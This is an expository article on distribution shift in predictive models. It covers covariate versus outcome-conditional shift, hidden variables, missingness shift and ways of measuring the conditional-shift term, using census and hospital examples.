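# When a change in outcomes given the features comes from variables the model never sees

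## Two kinds of distribution shift and the variables a dataset leaves out

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data used to build a predictive model and the data people later apply it to. It can arise when a hospital buys a sepsis alarm built from other hospitals' patients, or when a bank scores this year's applicants with a model fitted to last year's. Predictions often get worse in these situations, for two broad reasons. The new population may contain a different mix of cases, or cases that look identical in the data may have different outcomes. In the second case, people often suspect that the cases differ in something nobody recorded.

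Income prediction is a clear example. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, built several prediction tasks from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. In the income task, a model uses ten features to predict whether a working adult earns more than $50,000 a year: age, schooling, occupation, type of employer, usual weekly hours, marital status, position in the household, place of birth, sex and race. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, trained a classifier for this task on 20,000 Californians and tested it in Puerto Rico, where its accuracy fell from 81.4% to 71.8%.

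The two populations are fairly similar in sex and race. White men, for instance, make up 33% of the Californian records and 35% of the Puerto Rican ones. But about 41% of the Californians earn more than $50,000, compared with about 11% of the Puerto Ricans. A rule that put every Puerto Rican below that threshold would have been right 89% of the time, far more often than the imported model. Most of that model's errors must therefore be predictions of more than $50,000 for people who earn less.

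Those totals could differ even if similar people earned the same in both places, since Puerto Rico might just have fewer graduates and managers. So Liu and colleagues compared the two places only over combinations of features common in both. They attributed 89% of the lost accuracy to different outcomes among people with the same recorded features, and found large differences between the two places for college graduates in business and educational jobs.

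### Definitions

The population that supplied the training data is the source, with distribution P; here it is California. The population where the model goes to work is the target, with distribution Q. The recorded facts are the features, X, and the thing to predict is the outcome, Y. Any joint distribution of features and outcomes splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

P(X) is how common each combination of features is, for example being a 45-year-old manager with a degree who works forty hours a week. P(Y | X) is the chance of each outcome among people who share a combination. For the target, these are Q(X) and Q(Y | X), and either can differ from its counterpart in P.

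In covariate shift, Q(X) differs from P(X) while Q(Y | X) = P(Y | X). Puerto Rico has more or fewer of those managers, but they have the same chance of earning $50,000 as those in California. In outcome-conditional shift, Q(Y | X = x) differs from P(Y | X = x) for at least some feature values x. Other authors call this Y|X shift, concept shift or conditional shift. The two conditional distributions can be compared only where the populations overlap, meaning at feature values that occur in both. If California had no sugar-cane farmers, we could not learn from any data whether Californian and Puerto Rican cane farmers are equally likely to earn $50,000.

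Real shifts usually mix the two. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, judge that most shifts in healthcare do. They also describe label shift, which comes from splitting the joint distribution the other way, into P(Y) and P(X | Y). In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) does not, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. By Bayes' rule, a patient with a given symptom is then more likely to have the disease, so label shift generally causes outcome-conditional shift too.

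### Why reweighting repairs only one of them

The standard repair for covariate shift is to reweight the old data. Suppose graduates are three times as common in the target as in the source. Counting each source graduate three times makes the training set resemble the target, and in general each source case gets the weight w(x) = Q(x)/P(x). The average loss that matters for a model f is its loss in the target:

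Σₓ Q(x) Σᵧ Q(y | x) · loss(f(x), y)

The weighted source data estimate a slightly different quantity:

Σₓ Q(x) Σᵧ P(y | x) · loss(f(x), y)

Under covariate shift, P(y | x) = Q(y | x), so reweighted source data can stand in for target data if the two overlap enough. Under outcome-conditional shift, P(y | x) and Q(y | x) differ, and weights that depend only on x can't correct the difference. Suppose the source data contain 100 managers with identical features, 60 of whom earn above the threshold. Tripling the weight of all 100 gives the equivalent of 180 high earners out of 300, which is still 60%. If the true share among such managers in the target is 20%, the reweighted data are still off by 40 percentage points.

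A more sophisticated model of the same features doesn't solve this, because no single prediction for this group is best in both the source and the target. Predicting "above" is right for 60% of the group in the source and 20% in the target, while predicting "below" is right for 40% and 80%. Liu and colleagues describe this as a possible inherent trade-off, in which a model that does well on one population may have to do worse on another.

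In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) suggest different remedies for different causes of a performance drop. If the target has more of the cases that were already hard in the source, they suggest reweighting. If it has cases the source rarely or never contained, they suggest collecting and labelling those. If outcomes given the features have changed a lot, they suggest either collecting new labels from the target or finding extra features X′ such that the outcome given X and X′ is similar in the source and the target.

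People can easily pick the wrong remedy because they often notice only the change in the features. Butler and colleagues give an invented but realistic example of a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the input data differ and try importance weighting, which barely helps. The hospitals turn out to use different monitoring equipment, so the same patient would get different readings at each, and a given reading no longer corresponds to the same risk of sepsis. The hospital needed to calibrate the measurements instead.

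### Variables outside the data

A hidden variable, written U, affects the outcome but is missing from the features. Lifestyle is an example when a model predicts disease from records that omit diet and exercise. A confounder, which can be recorded or hidden, influences both a feature and the outcome, as age does for smoking and lung cancer. A hidden variable need not be a confounder, because it can affect the outcome without influencing any feature.

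A proxy is a measured variable that carries information about one that is hard to measure. For example, the biomarker p-tau217 indicates whether a patient has the amyloid deposits of Alzheimer's disease. A domain-level variable has one value for everyone in a population, such as a clinic's policy on prescribing the dementia drug donepezil. A prescription is a sign that severe dementia is near if the clinic's doctors hold the drug back until symptoms are advanced, but a much weaker sign if they prescribe it when symptoms first appear. Data from a single clinic cannot show this difference, because the policy does not vary within the clinic.

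With U standing for the relevant variables that the dataset omits, the claim under examination is that outcome-conditional shift often arises when these two conditions hold together:

- The mechanism is stable: Q(Y | X, U) = P(Y | X, U). Two people alike in everything relevant, recorded or not, have the same chances in both populations.
- The unrecorded variables have shifted: Q(U | X) ≠ P(U | X). People who look alike in the recorded features differ, on average, in the unrecorded ones.

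When both are true, the apparent change in how features relate to outcomes is an ordinary covariate shift in X and U together. Someone who recorded U in both populations could in principle use reweighting again, as long as the populations also overlapped on U.

Either condition can be false, and P(Y | X) can also change for other reasons. Cai and colleagues list changes in measurement error and user behaviour as possible causes, alongside changes in the distributions of unrecorded confounders. Butler and colleagues add selection, where the process that decides who gets into the data distorts the relationship between features and outcome. They stress that a changed mechanism, a shifted hidden confounder and selection bias can all produce the same change in P(Y | X), so finding that change may not be enough to identify its cause.

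### Where the idea came from

In machine learning the idea goes back at least to research on concept drift, the problem of learning a rule from a stream of examples while the rule keeps changing. Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, traced such changes to a context that the learning program cannot observe. For example, "mild weather" means different temperatures in Siberia and in Central Africa. A more practical example is a system Kubat had built earlier to move work from overloaded computers in a cluster to idle ones. Whether a computer was overloaded depended on its mix of disk, processor and memory demands, but Widmer and Kubat report that the system had access only to queue lengths. The workload was the hidden context, so queues of the same length could require different decisions at different times.

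The programs adapted to the context without recording it. They learned from a window of recent examples, shrank the window when falling accuracy suggested a change, and in some versions stored old rules in case an earlier context returned. This method needs the correct answer right after each prediction, which the problem setup provided. A model moved from one state to another often has few or no local outcomes to learn from.

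Researchers did not settle on one vocabulary for these changes. *Retiring Adult* and the census studies that followed use the term "distribution shift", while *A Framework for Generating Data to Simulate Changing Environments* notes the competing term "population drift" and tries to avoid "concept drift" to prevent confusion.

The same concern also arises in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of treatments and policies. *Inverse Confounding Analysis* (2026) restates it in its standard form. Random assignment to treatment breaks the systematic link between who gets treated and every other baseline factor, measured or unmeasured. Without randomization, an analyst can compare treated and untreated people within strata, such as people of the same age and sex, but this accounts only for recorded factors. Comparing Californians and Puerto Ricans with the same features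 is a stratified comparison. Because nobody assigned people to the two places at random, any remaining difference may come from the place or from unrecorded differences between the people.

The lecture slides *Language for Distribution Shifts* (2025) describe covariate shift as the traditional focus of machine learning, and changes in P(Y | X) caused by unobserved factors as the traditional focus of causal inference. Butler and colleagues combine the two as "confounder shift", a change in the distribution of a hidden variable that influences both features and outcome. P(X), P(Y) and P(Y | X) then all change, even though every causal mechanism stays the same.

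### Why tables are more exposed than labelled images

Most research on robustness to distribution shift has used images and text, where changes in the outcome given the features are less of a concern. People label a photograph "dog" by looking at it, so the pixels contain nearly everything that determined the label, and the same photograph would get the same label in another country. Liu and colleagues expect strong shifts of this type to be rare in such data, except where labelling noise is severe.

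A person's income depends on their employer, the local labour market and much of their personal history, and ten census columns capture only part of that. In an example from the lecture slides, the average rent for a one-bedroom flat is $3,075 in Manhattan and $1,050 in Pittsburgh. If a table lists the number of bedrooms but not the city, the same row has two very different correct answers.

Ding and colleagues explain the contrast using the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any predictor could reach with the given features. They take it to be zero for perceptual tasks such as vision and almost certainly far from zero for their census tasks. On the nationwide income data, gradient-boosted decision trees, a strong method for tables, reached 79.7% accuracy, against 63.1% for always predicting the more common answer. They believe well-tuned tree models are already close to the limit on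 these datasets. If they are right, better algorithms using the same columns could not remove most of the remaining error. Hidden variables could account for some of that error, but its existence does not prove that those variables shift. Pure chance would also leave errors, and if it worked the same way everywhere, it would not make the model less accurate in a new place.

Image and speech datasets, like tables, can leave out relevant variables. *A Framework for Generating Data to Simulate Changing Environments* mentions illumination in image recognition and accents in speech recognition as possible hidden contexts. Medical images are a stronger example. In the melanoma case that Butler and colleagues work through, the label is a biopsy result, which depends on the state of the tissue and not on what a viewer could see in the photograph. The image is therefore an incomplete record of the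 patient, much as a census row is an incomplete record of a worker. An ordinary labelled photograph avoids this problem because the labeller used the same information the model gets.

Liu and colleagues examined tabular data from census and traffic records. In 87.2% of the 169 source–target pairs with a large loss of accuracy, outcome-conditional shift accounted for more than half of the loss. They conjecture that missing features explain this. The figure is consistent with that conjecture, but it would be equally consistent with the mechanisms themselves differing from place to place.

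## How a shift in an unseen variable changes the outcome given the features

Imagine a group of people who share every recorded feature, such as age, sex and place of birth, in a dataset that omits schooling. In both the source and the target, 80% of the group's graduates and 20% of its non-graduates have jobs. But graduates make up 30% of the group in the source and 70% in the target, so the group's employment rate differs:

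- Source: 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38%
- Target: 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%

Graduates have the same chance of a job in the target as in the source, and so do non-graduates. But to an analyst without the schooling data, people with identical records seem to have much better job prospects in the target.

Leaving out schooling also makes predictions less accurate. Without it, the best single guess for this group in the source is "not employed", which is right 62% of the time there but only 38% in the target. A model that included schooling would predict that graduates are employed and everyone else is not, and would be right 80% of the time in both places.

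### The mixing identity

The same calculation works for any hidden variable. Let e stand for the population, either source or target. To find the chance of outcome y among people with features x, split those people by their value u of the hidden variable, take the chance of y within each part, and average the results according to the size of each part. By the law of total probability,

Pₑ(y | x) = Σᵤ Pₑ(y | x, u) · Pₑ(u | x)

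If the mechanism is stable, Pₑ(y | x, u) is the same in both populations and no longer needs its subscript:

Pₑ(y | x) = Σᵤ P(y | x, u) · Pₑ(u | x)

Only the weights Pₑ(u | x) can now differ between populations, so any change in the outcome given the features must come from them. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, use this argument to prove that P(Y | X) can change when only the distribution of a confounder changes. In their medical example, severely ill patients are more likely to get a treatment and less likely to recover. If the mix of mild and severe cases changes, the association between treatment and recovery can change even though the treatment works as well as before.

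Subtracting the source from the target gives the size of the change:

Q(y | x) − P(y | x) = Σᵤ P(y | x, u) · [Q(u | x) − P(u | x)]

When U has only two values, the change in the outcome rate is the difference in that rate between the two values, multiplied by the change in the share of people with the higher-rate value. Employment is 60 percentage points higher among graduates than non-graduates, and the graduate share rises by 40 points, so the group's employment rate rises by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, or 24 points, from 38% to 62%. Whatever the mix of graduates and non-graduates, the group's rate stays between 20% and 80%, which limits how large a change schooling could explain.

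### A covariate shift in the larger set of variables

Under a stable mechanism, the full distribution in each population is

Pₑ(x, u, y) = Pₑ(x, u) · P(y | x, u)

This is the definition of covariate shift, with the pair (X, U) in place of X. Reweighting therefore works again if someone records schooling. Among 100 members of the group in the source, 24 of the 30 graduates and 14 of the 70 non-graduates have jobs. To match the target, each graduate gets a weight of 70/30 and each non-graduate 30/70. The weighted number of people with jobs is 56 + 6 = 62 out of 100, which is the target's rate. The calculation needs the target's graduate share but not its employment data.

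Reweighting also needs overlap on U, which is impossible for a domain-level variable that differs between the populations. For example, when two states have different eligibility rules for food stamps, everyone in the source lives under one rule and everyone in the target under the other, so no reweighting of the source can reproduce the target.

An analyst can make any shift fit the mixing identity by letting U be a domain-level variable such as the name of the population, because P(y | x, u) is then stable by construction. So being able to write a shift in this form is no evidence that a hidden variable caused it. The explanation is informative when U is something specific and measurable, like schooling, that varies within each population.

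For language models, the unseen variables can include information that was in the input. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) assumes covariate shift given the full text and any relevant facts outside it, such as attributes of the people who wrote or labelled it. But a language model works from a numerical representation of the text, which loses some of the detail a human reader could see. If the lost detail affects the outcome and differs between source and target, adjusting for the representation alone leaves an error.

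### A slope that changes sign

With numerical outcomes, a hidden variable can reverse a trend. Suppose that in every population

Y = βX + γU + noise

and that the best straight-line prediction of U from X in population e is αₑ + δₑX. Substituting this for U gives the best straight-line prediction of Y from X alone:

γαₑ + (β + γδₑ)X

The fitted slope is β + γδₑ, where γδₑ is the part of U's effect that a regression on X cannot separate from the effect of X.

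To put numbers on Barboza and colleagues' example, let X be the dose of a drug, U the severity of the illness and Y a recovery score. Each extra unit of the drug raises the score by 1 (β = 1), and each extra unit of severity lowers it by 2 (γ = −2). At one hospital, doctors give slightly larger doses to sicker patients, so severity rises by 0.1 per unit of dose, and the fitted slope of Y on X is 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. At another, doctors reserve large doses for the sickest patients, so severity rises by 0.8 per unit of dose, and the slope is 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6. Patients on higher doses do better at the first hospital and worse at the second, although the drug has the same effect per unit at both.

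Statisticians call γδₑ omitted-variable bias, because someone who wants to know the drug's effect, β, gets β + γδₑ instead. But if dose is the only information available, 0.8 is the best slope for prediction at the first hospital, because dose also helps predict severity. At the second hospital, dose is related to severity differently, so the best slope changes by γ times the change in δₑ, which is −2 × 0.7 = −1.4, and becomes −0.6. Using the drug's true effect as the slope would not fix the model, because 1 is even further from −0.6 than 0.8 is.

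A change in αₑ also matters. If the second hospital's patients were sicker by the same amount at every dose, the slope would stay at 0.8, but the imported model would overestimate every patient's recovery score by a constant.

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) show a related reversal in a simulation where populations differ in the average value of U. Y rises with X within each population, but a regression on X fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. A regression that also used U had the lowest error.

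In another simulation by Reddy and colleagues, X is 0.3U plus noise, Y is X − 2U plus noise, and U averages −2 in one training population and 2 in the other. Suppose, for illustration, that U and the noise in X each have a variance of 1 within a population. Then in both populations δₑ is about 0.28 and Y rises by about 0.45 per unit of X. But the population with high U has an average X that is 1.2 higher and an average Y that is 6.8 lower. Pooling equal numbers from the two raises δ to about 1.03, so the slope becomes 1 − 2 × 1.03, or about −1.07. The pooled line mostly reflects the difference between the two populations and fits neither of them well.

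### Which observed distributions move

A shift in U does not always change P(Y | X). Which distributions change depends on whether U affects the outcome, the features or both, and on whether the features affect the outcome or the outcome affects the features. In the table, an arrow points from cause to effect, and "moves" means that the distribution can change and usually will.

| Causal structure | P(X) | P(Y) | Y given X | X given Y |
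|---|---|---|---|---|
| U → Y ← X | same | moves | moves | moves |
| U → Y → X | moves | moves | moves | same |
| U → X → Y | moves | moves | same | moves |
| U → X ← Y | moves | same | moves | moves |
| U → X, U → Y, X → Y | moves | moves | moves | moves |

**U affects only the outcome.** Suppose two hospitals run the same randomized trial of a treatment, but the second has sicker patients. A coin toss decides who gets the treatment, so severity (U) does not affect treatment (X), and P(X) is the same at both hospitals. Recovery rates are lower at the second hospital among both treated and untreated patients, but monitoring only the model's inputs would not reveal this difference.

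The benefit of the treatment can also differ between the two trials, because randomizing within each trial does not make the two hospitals' patients alike. Suppose the treatment raises recovery from 90% to 95% in mild cases and from 20% to 50% in severe ones. If 20% of patients are severe, the average benefit is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 percentage points. If 60% are severe, it is 20 points. Barboza and colleagues make the general point that the effect at a given severity stays fixed while the average effect changes with the mix of patients.

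If the outcome affects the features, as when a disease causes symptoms, a shift in the unseen variable U produces label shift. For example, contaminated water might make an infection more common without changing how often the infection causes a fever.

**U affects only the features.** If an advertising campaign persuades more older people to visit a clinic and is otherwise unrelated to their health, the clinic's patients get older but the risk at each age stays the same. This is ordinary covariate shift. If the outcome also affects the features, the risk for given features changes, as in Butler and colleagues' sepsis example, where U is the hospital's equipment. The equipment has no effect on who has sepsis, so it is not a hidden variable in the sense defined earlier, but recording which equipment took each reading would still remove the apparent change.

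**U affects both X and Y.** Severity influences the dose that doctors choose and the patient's chance of recovery, so all four distributions in the table can change together. *Learning When the Concept Shifts* (2024) describes this case as comparatively neglected in research on adapting models to new populations. According to Reddy and colleagues, hidden variables usually affect both features and outcomes in practice, so methods that rely on either P(Y | X) or P(X | Y) staying fixed can fail. The joint distribution of X and Y given U does stay fixed, but nobody can observe it without recording U.

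### When a hidden shift leaves no trace

The mixing identity also implies that a hidden variable U is harmless if it adds no information about the outcome once X is known, so that P(y | x, u) is the same for every u. Suppose parental wealth affects a person's chance of a job only through their schooling, which the dataset records. Then a change in parental wealth cannot change the employment rate among people with the same schooling. Barboza and colleagues prove more generally that a change in one variable's mechanism does not change the distribution of the outcome given a recorded variable if conditioning on that recorded variable blocks every path from the changed variable to the outcome.

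The overall share of graduates can rise without changing the outcome given the features. This happens when the target has more people from groups where graduates are common, but Pₑ(u | x) stays the same. The outcome given the features can also change while the overall share of graduates stays the same. Suppose two equally large groups have the employment rates from the running example. In the source, graduates make up 30% of group A and 70% of group B, and in the target these shares swap. Half of all people are graduates and half have jobs in both populations, so comparing these totals would not reveal that the employment rate has risen from 38% to 62% in group A and fallen from 62% to 38% in group B.

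Finally, the effects can cancel if schooling has three levels. With only graduates and non-graduates, they can't cancel within a group, because the change is a product of two numbers and is zero only if one of them is. Suppose 20% of people with no qualification, 50% of people with a vocational one and 80% of graduates have jobs. If the three levels make up 20%, 60% and 20% of the group in the source, and 40%, 20% and 40% in the target, the employment rate is 50% in both. A model trained without schooling would work equally well in both, but only by luck, and the effects might not cancel in a third population.

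Lin and colleagues find similar conditions when they bound the error in estimating a model's average loss in the target from reweighted source data. Their bound is a product whose factors include how much of the loss the omitted variables explain, how much of the difference between the populations they explain, and how strongly those two contributions are correlated. If any of these is zero, so is the error from omitting the variables. But the correlation is an average over the whole population, so the estimate of the average loss can be correct only because errors in individual groups offset one another.

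### Features recorded in only one population

A variable can also be hidden in one population and visible in the other. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) gives an example from the electronic records of a regional healthcare provider. Of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19, the records marked only 40.5% as vaccinated, while data from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention put the share of vaccinated adults in the region between 75.7% and 90.3%. Zhou and colleagues think many patients were vaccinated elsewhere, such as at a pharmacy, and nobody told the provider. If the provider added a vaccination question to its intake form, the recorded rate would jump without any change in the patients.

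Zhou and colleagues call this missingness shift. The true features and outcomes have the same distribution in both populations, but the process that determines which values get recorded differs. In the hardest version, a missing value appears as a zero, so nobody can tell an unvaccinated patient from one whose vaccination the provider never heard about.

The mixing identity explains why a shift in an unseen variable changes the outcome given the recorded features. Suppose 80% of patients are vaccinated and the records capture half of those vaccinations. Then 60% of patients have no vaccination mark, and two-thirds of them are vaccinated. If a new form captures 95% of vaccinations, only 24% of patients have no mark, and one-sixth of them are vaccinated. Suppose 2% of vaccinated and 10% of unvaccinated patients need hospital treatment under either form. The risk for a patient without a mark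 then rises from 4.7% to 8.7%, only because a smaller share of these patients are vaccinated.

A separate column stating whether the provider knows a patient's vaccination status would solve the problem if the provider obtains this information at random. Patients known to be vaccinated would have a 2% risk, those known to be unvaccinated 10%, and those of unknown status 3.6%, both before and after the new form. The form would change only the sizes of these groups. Zhou and colleagues prove that adding such a column reduces missingness shift to covariate shift when the recording of a value is independent of the other variables or depends only on features that are always available. The result need not hold if, for example, doctors skip a test because a patient looks well and nobody records that impression.

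A feature that exists in the source and is absent in the target can do more damage. Adapting one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, let W be a feature with a variance of 1, and let

X = 2W + noise
Y = X − 2W + noise

where each noise term also has a variance of 1. A model trained on both features learns the correct rule, X − 2W. If the target's system fills the W column with zeros, the same model predicts X, and its mean squared error is 5. Always predicting the average of Y would give an error of only 2, because the two effects of W on Y cancel. The best prediction from X alone is 0.2X, with an error of 1.8. This slope again follows from β + γδ: the slope of W on X is 0.4, and 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. By choosing other coefficients, Zhou and colleagues show that a model transferred without adaptation can be worse than predicting the average by any factor.

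Deleting W from the source data and retraining fixes the model in this example, because the relationship between X and Y is the same in both populations. When the target sometimes records a feature, but less often than the source does, Zhou and colleagues blank out source values at random until the recording rates match. They can estimate how many values to blank out by comparing how often the feature is non-zero in each population, without knowing the true rate of missing values in either.

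These corrections generally worked as well as or better than no correction when missingness was simulated to meet their assumptions, but they did worse on real hospital records. Zhou and colleagues trained linear models to predict death within 48 hours at one hospital and tested them at another, then repeated this in the other direction (3,006 patients from one hospital and 2,663 from the other). They measured how often a model ranked a patient who died above one who survived, where 50% is chance. The uncorrected models scored 59% in one direction and 58% in the other, while the corrected ones scored between 51% and 56%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the hospitals also differed in their patients' underlying features and outcomes, and that doctors' decisions about whom to test made the missing values far from random.

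## Measuring the conditional-shift term and what a new feature does to it

Two common measures can show whether adding schooling to a dataset has made outcome-conditional shift smaller. One is how much of a particular model's lost performance comes from the shift. The other, which involves no model, is how much knowing which population people belong to helps in predicting their outcomes from their features.

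### Splitting a performance drop into three parts

Cai and colleagues developed the first measure, DISDE (distribution shift decomposition). It uses a fixed model's average loss among people with the same features x, written R_P(x) in the source and R_Q(x) in the target. If the loss counts mistakes, this average is the share of those people for whom the model's prediction is wrong.

Comparing the two requires overlap, so DISDE uses a third, artificial mix of features, the shared distribution S, which contains only feature values found in both populations. The difference between target loss and source loss is then the sum of three terms:

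- Change of mix, source to shared: E_S[R_P(X)] − E_P[R_P(X)]
- Change of outcomes given the features: E_S[R_Q(X) − R_P(X)]
- Change of mix, shared to target: E_Q[R_Q(X)] − E_S[R_Q(X)]

E_S is an average over the shared distribution, E_P over the source, and E_Q over the target. The middle term is the conditional-shift term, because the mix of features stays fixed while the outcomes change from the source's to the target's. The intermediate quantities cancel, so the three terms add up to the whole drop.

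Cai and colleagues define the shared distribution by

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

where p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of x in the source and the target, and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The formula gives most weight to feature values that are common in both populations, and none to values that one of them lacks.

Suppose a model predicts employment, and the only recorded feature is whether a person is under 25.

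| | Source share | Target share | Shared share | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 80% | 20% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 25 and over | 20% | 80% | 50% | 30% | 50% |

For both age groups, p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)) is 0.16, so the shared distribution is half young and half old. The model's error rate is 14% in the source and 44% in the target. On the shared distribution, the error rate is 20% under the source's outcomes and 35% under the target's. The three terms are therefore 6, 15 and 9 percentage points, and outcome-conditional shift accounts for half of the 30-point drop in accuracy.

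Real datasets have too many feature combinations to tabulate in this way, and nobody can draw a sample from an artificial distribution. DISDE gets around both problems with a second classifier:

1. Pool the source and target cases, and train a classifier to predict from the features which population each case came from. It does not use the outcomes.
2. Weight each source case by the classifier's probability that it came from the target, and each target case by the probability that it came from the source. If the two samples differ in size, correct the probabilities for that.
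3. Compute the model's weighted average loss in each population. The difference between the two is the conditional-shift term.

In the example, the classifier gives a young person a 20% chance of coming from the target and an older person an 80% chance. Weighting the source by these numbers turns its 80:20 mix of young to older people into 0.16 to 0.16, the even mix the formula requires. A case the classifier can place with certainty gets a weight of zero. The method needs outcomes from the target, but only enough to estimate an average loss, which usually takes far fewer cases than training a new model.

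To check the method against a known answer, Cai and colleagues trained an employment model on people aged 25 or under and tested it on the general population. Their data came from one census and they selected only on age, which was one of the features, so the shift should have been purely covariate shift. DISDE attributed 17.2 of the 17.4 points lost to the step from the shared to the target mix, and −0.01 points to outcome-conditional shift, with a standard error of about half a point.

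The size of the conditional-shift term depends on the shared distribution S. In the table, errors rise by 10 points among the young and 20 among the old, so the term would be 12 points if averaged over the source's mix and 18 if averaged over the target's. Cai and colleagues tried other definitions of S on their data and found that their qualitative conclusions changed little.

The term also depends on one model's losses, so it can miss a shift that does not affect them. If a model predicts that everyone in a group has a job, and the group's employment rate rises from 60% to 80%, its error rate falls from 40% to 20%. This large change in the outcome given the features makes a negative contribution to the term, which could cancel the contribution of a harmful change in another group.

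### Measuring the same shift in bits

Reddy and colleagues measure shift with mutual information, which does not depend on a model. Let E be a label that says which population a person belongs to, and pool equal numbers from the source and the target. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about an outcome, in bits. It is 1 bit for an outcome with a 50% chance, 0.722 bits for one with an 80% or 20% chance, and zero for a certain one. The conditional-shift term is then the reduction in uncertainty about Y from learning E, for someone who already knows X:

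I(Y; E | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, E)

It is zero exactly when the outcome given the features is the same in both populations, wherever they overlap.

In the previous section's graduate example, people with identical records had a 38% chance of a job in the source and 62% in the target. In a pool with equal shares of both populations, their chance is 50%, so the uncertainty about whether they have a job is 1 bit. Within either population, the uncertainty is 0.958 bits. The conditional-shift term is the difference, about 0.042 bits.

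Now let someone record a new feature, Z. By the chain rule of mutual information, the total that E and Z together reveal about Y does not depend on which of them comes first:

I(Y; E | X) + I(Y; Z | X, E) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(Y; E | X, Z)

Rearranging gives the conditional-shift term after the new feature:

I(Y; E | X, Z) = I(Y; E | X) − [I(Y; Z | X) − I(Y; Z | X, E)]

The first quantity in the brackets is how much Z helps predict the outcome in the pooled data, where each person's population is unknown. The second is how much Z helps, on average, within a single population. A new feature shrinks the conditional-shift term exactly when it helps more in the pooled data than it does, on average, within a population.

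Schooling meets this condition. Half of the pooled group are graduates, and learning whether someone is one cuts the uncertainty about their job from 1 bit to 0.722, a reduction of 0.278. Within either population, 70% of people have the same schooling status, so learning it reduces the uncertainty by less, 0.236 bits. The difference of 0.042 bits equals the original term, which therefore falls to zero.

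### What happens to the covariate term

The chain rule also shows what a new feature does to covariate shift, which in this notation is the information that the features carry about the population:

I(X, Z; E) = I(X; E) + I(Z; E | X)

Mutual information is never negative, so this can only grow or stay the same. In the example it grows by about 0.119 bits, because graduates make up 30% of the group in the source and 70% in the target. The total recorded difference between the populations, across both kinds of shift, rises from 0.042 to 0.119 bits. Recording schooling therefore makes the two populations look more different, but reweighting can now correct the difference, which it couldn't before.

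The expression in brackets also equals I(Z; E | X) − I(Z; E | X, Y). The subtracted quantity cannot be negative, so the conditional-shift term can never fall by more than the covariate term rises. If people with the same recorded features have the same distribution of Z in both populations, adding Z cannot reduce the conditional-shift term, however well Z predicts the outcome. An analyst can check this before collecting any outcomes in the target population, by comparing the distribution of Z between the two populations among people with the same recorded features.

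The reverse exchange can happen when a training method removes information from the features. Cai and colleagues examined a domain-adversarial neural network, which learns internal features that predict the outcome but make the source and target hard to tell apart. The networks classified land use in satellite images, with training images from before 2013 and target images from 2016 onwards. Cai and colleagues applied DISDE to the networks' internal features. An ordinarily trained network lost 7.4 points of accuracy, nearly all through changes in the mix of features. The adversarial network lost 7.0 points, with 1.7 from changes in the mix and 5.3 from the conditional-shift term, which was about zero for the ordinary network.

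Estimating these quantities in bits is difficult when there are many features, and the published values need checking. Reddy and colleagues estimate a conditional-shift term of 2.118 for a dataset on whether households receive food stamps. But a yes-or-no outcome has at most 1 bit of entropy, so the term cannot be that large. It also conflicts with their other estimates for the same dataset. By the chain rule,

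I(Y; E | X) = I(Y; E) + I(X; E | Y) − I(X; E)

Their values for the three quantities on the right are 0.030, 0.126 and 0.108, which would make the conditional-shift term 0.048. Six of the other seven datasets have similarly high estimates, between 1.88 and 2.13. Reddy and colleagues report that all these values differ significantly from zero, but a significance test accounts only for random variation, not for bias in the estimator.

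### A feature that creates the shift

A new feature can also make outcome-conditional shift worse. Let V be a stable cause of the outcome, equal to 1 for half of the people in each population and 0 for the rest. In both populations, the outcome occurs for 80% of people with V = 1 and 20% of people with V = 0. Suppose a new column Z equals V in the source but 1 − V in the target, because the target's records use the opposite code. For example, a 1 might mean "has a degree" in one state's files and "has no degree" in the other's.

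Without the column, the outcome rate is 50% in both populations, and the conditional-shift term is zero. With the column, people with Z = 1 have an 80% outcome rate in the source and a 20% rate in the target. In the pooled data these average to 50%, so Z tells an analyst nothing about the outcome. Within either population it is worth 0.278 bits. The identity gives

I(Y; E | Z) = 0 − [0 − 0.278] = 0.278 bits

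Covariate shift stays at zero because half of the people in each population have Z = 1, so checking the distribution of the new column would not expose the problem. A model trained on the source would learn to predict the outcome for people with Z = 1, and would be right 80% of the time in the source but 20% of the time in the target. A model without the column would be right 50% of the time in both.

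Careful data cleaning might catch a reversed code, but the same pattern can arise when every record is correct. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways a patient characteristic V, such as age or body mass index, can be related to a disease Y. In both, V and Y each affect a biomarker X, such as a heart recording.

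In the first case, V is a cause of the disease and only its distribution changes between populations. The mechanism is then stable, so including V removes the outcome-conditional shift. In one simulation by Blaas and colleagues, high biomarker values are a sign of disease when V = 0, but low values are when V = 1. They built predictors with and without V for a source population where 40% of patients had V = 1. When more than 80% of patients in the target population had V = 1, the predictor without V did worse than random guessing, while the shift did not reduce the performance of the predictor with V.

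In the second case, V and the disease are associated only through some other factor, and the strength or direction of that association changes. Neither version of the model is then robust, and including V can make things worse. If half of the patients in each population were ill, and V matched disease status in 80% of patients in the source but 20% in the target, V alone would produce the same numbers as the reversed column.

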